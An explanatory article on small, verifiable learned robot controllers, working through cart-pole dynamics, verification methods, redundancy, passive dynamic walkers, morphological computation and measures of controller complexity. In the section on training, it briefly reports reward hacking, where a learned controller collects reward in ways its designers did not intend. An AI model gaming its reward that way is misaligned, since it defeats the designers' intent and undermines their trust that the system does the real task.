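# Small, verifiable learned robot controllers and the trade-off with redundancy

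## What do small, auditable and verifiable mean for a robot controller?

A robot controller is a function that turns what a robot senses into what its motors do. Engineers can write this function by hand from the equations of the robot's motion. In a learned controller, or policy, a computer fits the function to trial runs or examples. The function is usually a neural network, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Learned controllers are now used to race drones, fold laundry and operate espresso machines. Someone still has to vouch that the robot will behave as intended, but the formula may contain more numbers than anyone could read in a lifetime.

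A controller is small if it has few adjustable numbers. It is auditable if a person can inspect it and predict what it will do, and verifiable if software can establish, by proof or by sampling, that the robot meets a stated requirement. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue that the growth in complexity that made learned robots useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. If they are right, size matters a good deal, and keeping the controller small is one response.

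### One control cycle

The cart-pole is the usual small example. A cart runs along a straight track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle from vertical and angular velocity. The command is a single number, the force on the cart.

*Comparison of Reinforcement Learning algorithms applied to the Cart Pole problem* (2018) gives enough figures to work one cycle through. The cart's mass M is 0.711 kg, the pole's mass m is 0.209 kg, the distance l from hinge to the pole's centre of mass is 0.326 m, and a cycle lasts 0.02 seconds. Suppose the cart stands still in the middle of the track and the pole, also motionless, leans 0.05 radians (just under 3 degrees) to the right. The sensors deliver the state (0, 0, 0.05, 0). The controller returns a command of,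 say, 2 newtons to the right. With θ for the angle, ω for the angular velocity, F for the force and g for gravity, the pole's angular acceleration is

α = [(M + m) g sin θ − cos θ (F + m l ω² sin θ)] / [(4/3)(M + m) l − m l cos² θ]

which comes to about −4.66 radians per second squared. The minus sign means that the pole now accelerates back towards vertical; with no push at all the figure would be +1.36, and the pole would go on falling. The cart's own acceleration follows from a companion equation in *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark suite for learned controllers, and comes to about 2.52 metres per second squared.

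A simulator calculates the next state by multiplying each rate of change by the length of the cycle and adding the result to the old value. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) sets out this step line by line. The cart's velocity becomes 0.050 m/s and the pole's angular velocity −0.093 rad/s. Position and angle do not change in this cycle because both velocities were zero when it began. They start to change in the next cycle, when the controller receives the new state. The process repeats fifty times a second and is called a closed loop, because each command alters the state that the next command depends on.

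A rule that applies 40 newtons for every radian of lean would have produced that 2-newton push, but a usable controller needs all four numbers. This rule alone would not damp the motion, so the pole would keep swinging to and fro, and it would not bring the cart back to the middle of the track.

A physical robot's next state depends on friction, sensor error and everything else that the equations leave out. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, write the next state as s′ = f(s, a, w), where s is the current state, a is the command, and w is a disturbance that nobody knows in advance.

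### What a network computes, and how many numbers it holds

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a number called a bias, and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the sum. Cao and colleagues use tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. Another common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. Without an activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and "32×32" means two hidden layers of 32 units each. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

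For a cart-pole controller, with four inputs and one output, the count goes as follows.

| Connection | 2×2 network | 32×32 network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 4·2 + 2 = 10 | 4·32 + 32 = 160 |
| First to second hidden layer | 2·2 + 2 = 6 | 32·32 + 32 = 1,056 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 2 + 1 = 3 | 32 + 1 = 33 |
| Total | 19 | 1,249 |

With two hidden layers of width N, the network has N² + 7N + 1 parameters. The squared term soon dominates as N grows, and in the larger network the connections between the two hidden layers account for 85% of the parameters.

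Both networks are tiny compared with the models that now run general-purpose robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with about 5 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are in a backbone that processes images and language and 860 million are in a part that generates movements. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a 552-billion-parameter backbone to a robot, but notes that most such systems use far smaller ones, such as the 2-billion-parameter backbone of the robot model GR00T N1.7. At one parameter a second, reading the 32×32 network would take 21 minutes and reading π0.7 would take about 158 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the cart-pole controller receives four clean numbers while π0.7 receives camera images and written instructions and must cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Much of the dispute is over how much of the gap comes from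 the difficulty of the task and how much from the way people build and train these systems.

### How training sets the numbers

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward instead of choosing each weight by hand. The reward might be a point for every cycle in which the pole stays near vertical, and the computer adjusts the weights over many trial runs to increase the total. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one network, the actor, is the controller and a second, the critic, estimates the long-term reward. Training uses that estimate to adjust the actor.

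They use an evolution strategy, which needs no critic. The computer adds a small random change to all the weights at once and runs the robot in simulation, then subtracts the same change from the original weights and runs it again. It shifts the weights towards the version that scored higher, in proportion to the difference between the scores. Each training step averages these shifts over many such pairs.

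Imitation starts from demonstrations instead. People operate the robot while a recorder stores the sensor readings and the operator's actions. Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the readings. The objective of π0.7 has this form.

None of these methods guarantees safety. Manganaris and colleagues point to reward hacking, in which a controller collects reward in a way its designers did not intend, and to overfitting, in which a network matches its demonstrations closely but fails in other situations. Whichever method is used, the trained weights are not labelled with what they do, so training alone does not settle what anyone can claim about the controller.

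### Four kinds of assurance

Testing means running the robot, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases. If a cart-pole stays up from 50 starting positions, the tester can claim only that it stayed up from those 50. Testers can also search deliberately for failures, which researchers call falsification, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that a search that finds none gives no guarantee.

Auditing means that a person studies the controller itself. For example, anyone who reads the rule of 40 newtons per radian can see, without running a trial, that it ignores the cart's position. The auditor may then explain why the controller behaves as it does and predict what it will do in untested situations. How far to trust these claims depends on the auditor and on whether the controller is simple enough to understand by reading it. A controller with 19 parameters may be simple enough, but it is doubtful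 that one with 1,249 is, even if a person can read every parameter.

Statistical verification uses sampling to bound the probability that a controller will violate a requirement. Software draws starting states and disturbances at random, simulates each case, and checks for violations. If it finds none, the engineer may say, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, that the probability of a violation is at most ε. Cao and colleagues set both δ and ε to 1%. A controller that failed in more than 1% of cases would pass n independent runs with a probability below 0.99ⁿ, which drops under 1% at n = 459. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network, so 459 runs without a violation support the same claim for a network with 19 parameters as for one with 5 billion. A stricter claim requires more runs. Bounding the failure probability at one in a million, with the same confidence, takes about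 4.6 million.

The weakness of the 1% bound is that its probability refers to draws from the distribution the engineer chose. Suppose a controller fails whenever it starts in one corner of its starting region and nowhere else, and that corner accounts for half a per cent of the draws. The bound holds, but an operator who starts the robot in that corner every morning will see it fail each time.

Formal verification closes that gap, because it is a mathematical proof that covers every case in a stated set. The engineer may say that no starting state in the set, the awkward corner included, leads to a violation. Here size does come in. Curcio and colleagues note that whether such methods can be applied often depends on the network's architecture, on the model of the system and on how complicated the sets of states and disturbances are. (Usage varies: Cao and colleagues write of "formal statistical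 guarantees" for results that belong, in the terms used here, to statistical verification.)

### What a proof is about

Besides the controller, every proof of this kind needs a property, a set of cases and a model of the robot. For the cart-pole, the property might be that, throughout the first ten seconds, the cart stays within 0.35 m of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians of vertical, the limits that Cao and colleagues impose. The cases are the starting states and disturbances for which this must hold. Once the property is proved for a set of starting states, that set is the controller's verified operating region. The model is the robot's equations of motion.

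Even with a correct proof, a robot can fail because of the property, the set of states or the model used in the proof. A controller that jerks the cart back and forth until the motor burns out can satisfy the property as written for the full ten seconds. A bystander who knocks the pole may put the robot in a state outside the set. The model may also be wrong, as the cart-pole equations above assume no friction and every real hinge has some.

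Errors in the model have already caused robots to crash. Cao and colleagues trained one group of quadrotor controllers as corrections to a fixed, hand-derived controller. All of these passed statistical verification in simulation, but the best of them crashed the real aircraft. The researchers conclude that this happened mainly because the hand-derived part coped badly with the difference between the simulated quadrotor and the physical one. A formal proof that used the same model would have been equally vulnerable to that difference.

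### Redundancy, diversity, margin and robustness

Engineers have long used redundancy to prepare for situations their models don't cover. A redundant robot has more parts or capacity than its normal task needs, so it can keep working when something fails. For example, a six-legged robot that can still walk on five legs has redundancy in its legs. A controller can be redundant too, since its network may have more units than the task requires.

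Copies help only against failures that affect them separately. Two computers running the same network will keep working if one chip fails, but a sensor reading that makes one output a bad command will make the other do the same. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the remedy is diversity, which means redundancy whose parts work in different ways. A cart-pole has this diversity if it measures its pole's angle with both an encoder in the hinge and a camera beside the track, since grease in the hinge does not affect the camera.

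A safety margin is the distance between normal operation and the limit at which harm occurs. If the track ends 0.35 m from the centre and the cart stays within 0.25 m of the centre in normal operation, the margin is 0.10 m.

A robot is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably under disturbance, noise, damage or modelling error. For example, a cart-pole that stays upright when its angle readings are off by 5% is robust to that much sensor noise. Spare parts and margins can make a robot more robust, and so can training with noise in the simulator or building a body whose mechanics do part of the controller's work.

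### Where smallness and redundancy pull apart

A small controller gives an auditor less to read and a prover less to work through. But a proof holds only if its assumptions are true, and spare capacity, spare parts and wide margins are meant for when they aren't. Each addition also gives the auditor and the prover more to check. For example, a second sensor needs a rule for what happens when it disagrees with the first, and that rule can be wrong.

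It is unclear how seriously small size conflicts with redundancy. Yu and colleagues found that their 552-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 45.1% of simulated tasks with altered objects and scenes, against at most 31.3% for smaller ones. This suggests that extra capacity gives some tolerance of the unexpected, although the backbones also differed in design and pretraining, so size may not explain the whole difference. Cao and colleagues verified much smaller networks for controlling quadrotors and found that the larger ones tended to have smaller verified operating regions. They attribute this to their training method, which struggles when it has more weights to adjust. Neither result settles whether a robot that has to survive a broken sensor or a wrong model needs the extra capacity in its network, in its body or in a second controller, or whether it needs it at all.

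## How much of the control can the body do?

A robot's body can do part of its controller's work. A spring in the leg, for example, absorbs the shock of a landing before the controller receives any sensor signal about it, so the controller may need no rule for landings. Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich published a first set of design principles based on this idea in 1996. *New Robotics*, a 2005 overview by Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard, lists thirteen principles, three of which directly concern how large a controller has to be.

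### Three principles from one list

Cheap design means keeping a robot simple and exploiting the physics of the environment in which it works. Wheels, for example, need little control on a flat floor, such as those in most offices.

Redundancy, in this list, means that a robot's subsystems partly overlap in what they do but rely on different physical processes. A robot that can both see and feel gets spatial information from light and from contact, so it can still work in complete darkness, unlike a robot with ten cameras and no sense of touch. Pfeifer and colleagues conclude that merely duplicating components doesn't give useful redundancy. This is stricter than normal engineering practice, in which a second camera is useful as a backup if the first one breaks.

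Ecological balance means that a robot's sensors, motors and controller should match one another, and the task, in complexity. It also means that each task has a suitable division of labour between the body's shape, its materials and its controller. If the shape and materials are right, control often becomes much simpler.

The first two principles favour different designs. A robot that only crosses flat floors doesn't need legs, so cheap design leaves them out, while redundancy adds a second way of moving in case the robot meets a staircase. Pfeifer and colleagues see no contradiction, because even highly redundant systems such as people exploit gravity and friction. Pfeifer and Gomez, in *Interacting with the real world*, give the example of human walking, in which the leg swings forward passively.

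That example shows that one body can have both properties, but not that the redundancy has no drawbacks, and people have large brains to coordinate theirs. Pfeifer and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off. A machine that follows their principle of cheap design stops working when its surroundings change, and making it adaptive means adding redundancy. It is hard to say how much to add, since their principles are, as they admit, mostly qualitative.

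### A walk without a controller

The best-known example of cheap design is a machine that walks downhill with no controller. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes the idea, which came from a toy that rocks from foot to foot down a slope. McGeer's test machine had stiff legs about half a metre long, curved feet and a freely turning hip joint, with a centre leg that swung between outer ones.

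Someone starts the machine by hand at the top of a ramp. The foot on the ground acts as a pivot, and the leg above it tips forward like an upside-down pendulum, carrying the hip over the foot. As it does, the other leg swings forward from the hip like an ordinary pendulum. Its foot hits the ground when the leg is as far in front of the vertical as the first leg is behind it. The impact takes some of the machine's energy, and the legs swap roles. The next step begins slightly lower on the ramp, and the drop replaces the lost energy.

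The swinging leg's length and mass distribution set its timing, so it needs no clock. In McGeer's idealised model, a step lasts about 65% of the leg's natural pendulum period, regardless of stride length.

The walking speed also corrects itself. McGeer explains this with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls downhill on its bare spokes. At each impact the wheel keeps a fraction η of its rotational speed, where

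η = 1 − (1 − cos 2α) / (1 + r²)

Here 2α is the angle between neighbouring spokes, and r measures how far the wheel's mass lies from the hub, as a fraction of the spoke's length. With α = 0.3 radians and r = 0.5, values that McGeer uses to match his machine, η is about 0.86. Now let E be the wheel's kinetic energy just after an impact, and G the energy it gains by dropping to the next spoke. After the next impact its energy is

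E′ = η²(E + G)

G is the same at every step, while the loss grows with the energy. A wheel that is going too fast therefore loses more than it gains, and one that is going too slowly gains more than it loses. Any deviation from the steady energy shrinks by the factor η², or about 0.74, per step. A wheel with 20% too much energy is about 15% over after one step and about 4% over after five. (If the wheel is too slow to tip over the top of a spoke, it rocks back and stops.)

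The two-legged machine behaves similarly. On a slope of 2.5%, it took a step roughly every 0.63 seconds and moved at 0.46 metres per second. To test its stability, McGeer calculated how a small error at the start of one step carries over to the next. Errors in speed shrink to 70% with each step, and errors in the swing of the free leg almost vanish. A mismatch between stride length and speed shrinks to 83% and changes sign each time, so the machine alternates between strides that are too long and too short until it settles.

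These figures hold only for small errors. For larger ones, McGeer ran the full step-to-step equations and found that a passive walker can typically survive a push about a quarter as strong as the one that would topple the same machine standing still with its legs locked. Bands of pushes that the machine survives alternate with bands that it doesn't, so a tester who sees it withstand one push cannot assume that it will withstand every weaker one. Many passive walkers also fail if the supporting leg's starting speed is off by more than a few per cent. A little friction in the hip can make the gait impossible, and moving the legs' centre of mass by a few millimetres has a very noticeable effect.

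*An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes a two-legged toy that walks stably but falls over in every standing position. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a more human-looking walker, 85 cm tall, with knees and swinging arms. It walks down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre per second on 1.3 watts, all from gravity. McGeer's machine was not fully passive, since small motors lifted its feet clear of the ground. The motors wasted about 3 joules per step, while the walking itself used about 0.2.

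### What powered walkers had to add

A machine that can only walk downhill has few practical uses. McGeer planned to add power by having the trailing leg push off as it left the ground, with a controller that would read the machine's state only once per step. At the pace of his first machine, that would be about 1.6 times a second, compared with fifty times a second for the cart-pole controller.

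Later teams built walkers of this sort. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes two, from Cornell and Delft, that walk on level ground using small power sources in place of the slope. Their only sensors detect contact with the ground, and their only motor commands are on/off signals issued once per step. In *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker*, Tedrake, Zhang and colleagues (2004) likewise added motors to a passive walker with very few joints.

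The energy savings are large. One measure divides the mechanical work of the motors by the robot's weight times the distance it covers. Hoffmann and Pfeifer quote estimates of 0.055 for the Cornell walker, 0.08 for the Delft walker, about 0.05 for a person and 1.6 for Honda's humanoid Asimo. But Asimo can also climb stairs. Its controller plans the path of each joint and forces the body to follow it, which takes more energy and computation but lets the robot move in many more ways. Hoffmann and Pfeifer, who argue for relying on the body, still call control indispensable for versatile locomotion.

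McGeer found a reason to add some control even to a machine that walks well without it. A walker with a slightly unstable gait may withstand a harder push in mid-stride than one that recovers quickly from small disturbances. He suggests that a designer might therefore accept the unstable gait and steady it with a weak controller, making the machine harder to knock down.

### Morphological computation

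Pfeifer and colleagues use the term morphological computation for the part of a computational task that a robot's shape and materials perform instead of its controller. In the passive walker, the body does everything, but their four-legged robot Puppy also uses four motors in its hips and shoulders, which swing back and forth in a fixed rhythm. Its springy legs and flexible spine turn this motion into a running gait in which all four feet sometimes leave the ground. The controller receives no information about the ground, the robot's tilt or whether it is in the air. Changing only the delay between the front and hind legs varies the speed between 20 and 50 centimetres per second.

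A person could read Puppy's controller in a minute. They would still have little idea of how the robot moves, because the gait depends on the springs, on the position of the battery and on feet that slide easily over the floor. So an auditor who wants to predict the robot's behaviour has to study the body as well. Formal verification runs into a similar problem. Shrinking the controller leaves less of a network to analyse, but the equations of motion now have to describe springs and sliding feet accurately. Cheap design makes the controller smaller without necessarily making the closed loop simpler. (A later theorem gives the smallest controller that a given body needs, which is again a statement about the controller alone.)

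### When the niche changes

The passive walker works only on slopes of certain angles, and Puppy needs a slippery floor. Iida's *Cheap Design Approach to Adaptive Behavior* reports a common objection among roboticists that behaviour which depends on the environment will fail when the environment changes.

He replies that exploiting the body saves energy and computation. He adds that moving in the right way gives the sensors more orderly signals, which makes things easier to recognise, and that good mechanics reduce the number of behaviours a learning robot has to try. All three points may be true without answering the objection, since a robot can use little energy and computation, learn quickly, and still fall over on a new floor.

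Iida's simulation of a running four-legged robot gives a better answer. The robot runs differently when the friction of the ground changes, and Iida uses this as a source of information. An on/off switch in one foot records how long the foot stays in the air at each stride. If those times hardly vary, the robot is running steadily. Iida tried many combinations of rhythm and leg delay on three surfaces, with friction values of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and found that fewer combinations gave a steady run as friction rose. Given its rhythm, the robot can therefore estimate the friction from a switch that measures only contact. Its forward speed gives a second estimate through a different physical process, which is redundancy in Pfeifer's sense.

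This makes fragility useful within limits. The simulated robot can detect that the floor has changed, but choosing a new rhythm in response takes a larger controller than producing a fixed oscillation. Iida leaves open the question of when a robot needs sensory feedback.

Another option is to let the body change. Powers (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control*, describes a soft robot, developed by a larger team, with an inflatable inner bladder. The robot fills the bladder to become round and roll along flat ground, and empties it to lie flat and crawl like an inchworm up slopes of about 14 degrees. Crawling is ineffective on loose material, where the robot can inflate itself and roll again. Each gait suits a narrow set of conditions, so having both lets the robot handle more kinds of terrain. However, the robot must also decide when to switch, and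 if it chooses wrongly, it may have the wrong shape for the ground it is on.

### Does learning need more control than doing?

Unlike a passive walker, which has nothing to learn, a learned controller may need more complexity while it is learning than it uses later. Langer and Ay (2022) tested this in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, using simulated robots simple enough for the researchers to measure the information passing between all the parts.

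Each robot is a disc that has to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. It has two on/off sensors that detect walls and a third on/off signal that shows whether its body is touching one. Each of its two wheels turns either fast or slowly, so the robot can go straight ahead at two speeds or turn left or right. If it hits a wall, it sticks there until it has turned far enough for both sensors to be clear. The controller has two internal units, each either on or off. Together they have four possible states, while the three signals have eight, so the controller can't store a copy of what the robot senses.

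The robots learn with the help of a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next sensor reading. Some have an accurate model compiled directly from their own experience, while others must learn an internal model while learning to drive. Langer and Ay also varied whether each of the controller's two internal units receives the previous state of both units (a complete controller) or only its own (a split controller). For each combination of robot type and sensor length, they ran 1,000 random starting configurations for 20,000 steps each and measured the share of steps the robot spent not touching the wall.

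| Average share of steps not stuck | Complete controller | Split controller |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate world model | 33.83% | 33.69% |
| Learned world model | 15.21% | 8.01% |

Robots that moved at random and learned nothing scored 7.95%. The link between the two units made almost no difference when robots had an accurate model, but without one, robots that lacked the link did barely better than chance. Langer and Ay call a robot successful if it scores above 16.8%, a threshold they set so that the best third of the complete learners (33.3%) would pass. Only 2.1% of the split learners passed.

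To follow the controllers during learning, they used a measure called integrated information:

Φ = I(C¹ₜ₊₁ ; C²ₜ | C¹ₜ, Sₜ₊₁) + I(C²ₜ₊₁ ; C¹ₜ | C²ₜ, Sₜ₊₁)

C¹ and C² are the two internal units and S is the set of sensor signals. Each term is the information that one unit's last state gives about the other's next state, beyond what the other's own last state and the sensors give. In a split controller, Φ is zero. Morphological computation has a similar measure, I(Sₜ₊₁ ; Sₜ | Aₜ), where A is the command to the wheels. It is high when the current sensor readings give a lot of information about the next ones beyond what the command gives. The measure is a proxy because it registers any regularity between one reading and the next, whatever its cause.

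In the version they published in 2024, Langer and Ay report that Φ rose in successful learners for about the first 400 steps and then fell steeply, ending between roughly 0.05 and 0.15. In unsuccessful learners it stayed at about 0.3 to 0.38. The successful robots also ended with more morphological computation. Their explanation is that a robot needs a complex controller while it is learning how the world responds, and can then rely more on its body's interaction with the track. The few split learners that succeeded fit this explanation, because their internal world models had become unusually complex and seem to have made up for the missing link.

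The controllers had two units throughout training, and only the measured flow of information between those units fell, so this result doesn't support training a large controller and deploying a small one. A direct test would cut the link between the units in a successful robot after training and check whether the robot still avoids the walls. The cut might do little harm, since the link had little measured effect on the successful robots' actions by the end, but these experiments don't include that test.

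In robots with accurate models, however, split controllers learned as well as complete ones, so extra complexity in the controller didn't help when good predictions were available from elsewhere. An engineer with an accurate simulator may be closer to that situation and could perhaps train a small controller from the start. These results all come from one very easy task, on which a robot could count as successful while spending more than four-fifths of its time stuck to a wall. Langer and Ay acknowledge that harder tasks, or several tasks at once, might require a complex controller even after learning.

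### Bodies that make small controllers easier to train

Sensor placement can matter as much as the link between Langer and Ay's two units. Powers studied a robot with two driven wheels and two light sensors. The robot had to reach a light from four starting positions, which counted as four environments. Its controller had only two adjustable weights, so Powers could try 14,641 settings of them for each of 6,561 sensor placements.

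In a simplified mathematical model of the robot, 57 of the 14,641 controllers (0.4%) succeeded in all four environments when the sensors were in their usual symmetrical position at the front. When one sensor was towards the front and the other towards the back, 2,255 (15.4%) succeeded. A random guess at the weights was therefore about forty times more likely to work, although the controller was no larger. In further experiments, designs that scored well on this measure also took less effort to train. The front-and-back placement was the best of thousands for these four starting positions, so it may work less well for others.

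Powers also searched for bodies and controllers together, and found that as the search went on, the robots' sensors gave increasingly similar signals in the different environments. This helps to explain why a small controller can be enough, since it needs only one response to one kind of signal. Iida's robot, by contrast, relies on its sensors responding differently to each surface to detect a change in the floor. A body that makes every environment look alike to the sensors lets the controller stay small, but may also prevent it from detecting when the robot has left the conditions it was trained for.

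## How is a controller's complexity measured, and how low can it go in theory?

A parameter count describes how someone has written a controller down, and controllers with very different counts can produce exactly the same commands. Take a cart-pole rule that pushes with 40 newtons per radian of lean but never with more than 10 newtons. Two ReLU units are enough to build it:

F = ReLU(40θ + 10) − ReLU(40θ − 10) − 10

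At a lean of 0.05 radians, the units output 12 and 0, so the command is 2 newtons. At 0.5 radians, they output 30 and 10, and the command is capped at 10 newtons. This network has seven parameters. Replacing the first unit with 1,000 copies of itself, each with a thousandth of the original's output weight, produces a network with 3,004 parameters that gives the same command at every lean.

People therefore need other measures too if they have to read the controller, prove something about it or guess how it will behave in new situations.

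### What each measure counts

A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into linear regions. Within each region, the command is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The capped rule has three regions. The command is −10 newtons below −0.25 radians, 40θ newtons between −0.25 and 0.25 radians, and 10 newtons above 0.25 radians. The 1,000 copies all switch at the same lean, so they add no regions. Software identifies a region by listing which units are on.

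A network with 64 units, such as a 32×32 cart-pole controller built from ReLUs, has 2⁶⁴ possible on/off lists, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Real networks have far fewer regions. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that bounds the average number in an untrained network by the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. For 64 units and four inputs, the bound is about 17 million.

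They also counted the regions that trained controllers actually pass through, using 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 units on four simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, training increased the number of region changes along the final controller's path by about 50%. The number of changes per unit of path length was roughly proportional to the number of units, whatever the network's shape, so a 192-unit controller changes region about six times as often over the same distance as a 32-unit one. The extra changes are apparently unnecessary, since all 18 shapes were large enough to learn the task well.

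A unit is unstable if it can be either on or off within the inputs that a proof covers. If the proof covers leans of up to 0.2 radians, the capped rule has no unstable units, because the first unit is always on and the second is always off. For leans of up to 0.3 radians, both are unstable, and a verifier may have to check each unit both on and off. The number of unstable units is the complexity measure most directly related to the difficulty of a proof, since each one can add cases to check. But it depends on the inputs covered as well as the network. Neither this measure nor the number of linear regions applies directly to tanh networks, whose units don't switch on and off.

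A decision tree is often easier to read than a network. It applies a series of yes/no tests to the sensor readings and ends in a command, and its depth is the largest number of tests on any route. The capped rule becomes a tree of depth two, which tests whether the lean is below −0.25 and, if not, whether it is above 0.25. Depth limits the work of following one decision, but a tree of depth ten can have 1,024 endings, and someone who wants to understand the whole controller may have to read them all. Depth also doesn't measure how complicated each test is.

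Description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete description of a controller. The 1,000 copies hardly affect it, because "repeat this unit 1,000 times" is a short instruction. No general method can find the shortest description, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Description length matters for generalisation because a controller with a short description has little room to store the peculiarities of its training runs. Parameter count is a less reliable guide to generalisation, as Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) acknowledge in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*. A short description helps a reader only up to a point, since a few lines of code can produce commands that are very hard to predict.

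Information flow is the number of bits per second that pass from the sensors to the motors. A cart-pole controller that can only push left or right, fifty times a second, passes on at most 50 bits per second, however large its network is. Information flow determines whether control is possible, but it is of little use to an auditor because it doesn't measure anything inside the controller.

Pervan and Murphey (2020), in *Algorithmic Design for Embodied Intelligence in Synthetic Cells*, measure complexity by how a controller switches between commands. They design robots less than a tenth of a millimetre across, which are too small for a normal processor. One of their illustrations is a robot that has to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid by moving right, moving up or staying still. One controller does this with three internal states and another with fifteen. Their measure is the entropy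 of the switching,

h = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the possible switches and p is how often each one occurs. They prefer this to counting states because it reflects the connections between states, which someone has to build as physical circuits. For safety, however, it has a serious weakness. An emergency stop that accounts for one switch in 10,000 adds only about 0.001 bits, although an auditor has to check it as carefully as everything else.

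| Measure | Value for the capped rule | What it misses | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 (3,004 with the copies) | Whether the extra numbers change any command | Memory and training effort |
| Units | 2 (1,001 with the copies) | Whether the extra units do anything new | A rough estimate of linear regions |
| Linear regions | 3 | Which regions the robot enters | Reading, and some proofs |
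| Unstable units | 0 up to 0.2 radians, 2 up to 0.3 | Anything outside the chosen inputs | Proof |
| Tree depth | 2 | The number of branches and the difficulty of each question | Reading |
| Description length | About one line of algebra | How hard the description is to follow | Generalisation |
| Information flow | Depends on how the pole moves | The controller's internal structure | Whether control is possible |

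### Many policies, one behaviour

These measures all apply to an existing controller. Montúfar and colleagues asked how large a controller needs to be for a given body, and so quantified cheap design.

Suppose a robot has a finite set S of sensor readings and a finite set A of commands. Its policy is then a table with a row for each reading and a column for each command. Each entry π(s; a) is the probability that the robot gives command a when it reads s. Each row adds up to one, so the policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, where |S| and |A| are the sizes of the two sets.

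The body and its surroundings determine what happens next. Let w be their combined state, β(w; s) the probability that the sensors read s in that state, and α(w, a; w′) the probability that command a changes the state to w′. The robot's behaviour is the probability of each change of state:

P(w; w′) = Σₛ Σₐ β(w; s) π(s; a) α(w, a; w′)

This definition counts only the resulting movement, not the commands. Two policies are equivalent if they give the same P, and a body usually makes many policies equivalent. For example, a knee can turn only so far in a tenth of a second, so commands to turn it further all have the same effect.

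Sensors can also reduce the number of policy entries that matter. Montúfar and colleagues describe a maze with 400 locations and a robot with two eyes that respond to nearby walls. Each eye can return eight values, which would allow 64 combinations, but the eyes see some of the same walls, so only 15 combinations ever occur. The other 49 rows of the policy table don't affect what the robot does.

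P depends linearly on π, so the set of behaviours is a projection of the set of policies. The embodied behaviour dimension, d, is the dimension of this projection. It counts the independent ways in which behaviour can vary, not the number of behaviours, which may be infinite. d is at most the rank of β times the rank of α, where rank is the number of independent patterns in each, so poor sensors and a sluggish body both keep d low.

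For example, a policy for three readings and two commands consists of three probabilities, one for each reading, so the possible policies fill a cube. If d is 2, the behaviours form a flat shadow of that cube. Every point in the shadow is also the shadow of a point on one of the cube's faces, so the policies on the faces can produce every behaviour. On a face, one of the three probabilities is fixed at 0 or 1, so the robot always gives the same command for that reading, and the table has at most five non-zero entries instead of six.

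Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in the preprint of *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, prove the general version, that policies with at most |S| + d non-zero entries can produce every behaviour. Each reading needs at least one command, which accounts for |S| entries, and the body's freedom to behave differently adds at most d.

The last step is to turn entries into network units. They use a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off units that switch at random with probabilities set by the weights. Its hidden units connect to the inputs and outputs but not to one another. With m hidden units, such a network can approximate any table of probabilities that has up to m + 1 non-zero entries. It can therefore produce all the behaviours whenever

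m ≥ |S| + d − 1

### A six-legged test

The formula was tested on a simulated six-legged robot with a shoulder and a knee joint on each leg. The controller reads the twelve joint angles and sets twelve target angles ten times a second. Each angle is rounded to one of 16 values, which takes four bits, so the controller has 48 input bits and 48 output bits. The desired gait was a tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward.

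They recorded 100,000 steps of this gait and kept the most common sensor readings, which together made up 80% of the recording. This left 63 readings out of a possible 2⁴⁸. From the same recording, they estimated that d is 3 by comparing what happened after different commands for each reading. The formula then gives 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units.

A network with k input bits and n output bits needs at most ½ · 2ᵏ(2ⁿ − 1) hidden units to approximate every policy, whatever the body. For this robot, that is about 2⁹⁵, or 4 × 10²⁸, hidden units. Even the minimum is impractical, because a network needs at least about 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units to have enough parameters to reach every policy.

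Montúfar and colleagues then trained 100 networks at each size from 1 to 100 hidden units and ran each network ten times for 30 seconds. For each size they took the best of the 1,000 runs, to find out what a network of that size could do rather than how reliably training would find it. The best distance rose with size and approached the target gait's 20.6 metres at about 65 units. They conclude that their estimate is fairly tight.

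### How much of the saving comes from the body?

The formula gives a sufficient number of units, but neither it nor the experiment rules out a smaller network. The smaller networks performed worse, but all of them were trained with one standard procedure and fixed settings, so some may have had the capacity to walk and failed to learn how. A different kind of controller can be simpler. The target gait came from sine waves, one for each joint, which a few dozen numbers could describe. The sine-wave controller uses a clock and no sensors, while the 65-unit network has 6,353 parameters and must infer the stage of the stride from its joint angles.

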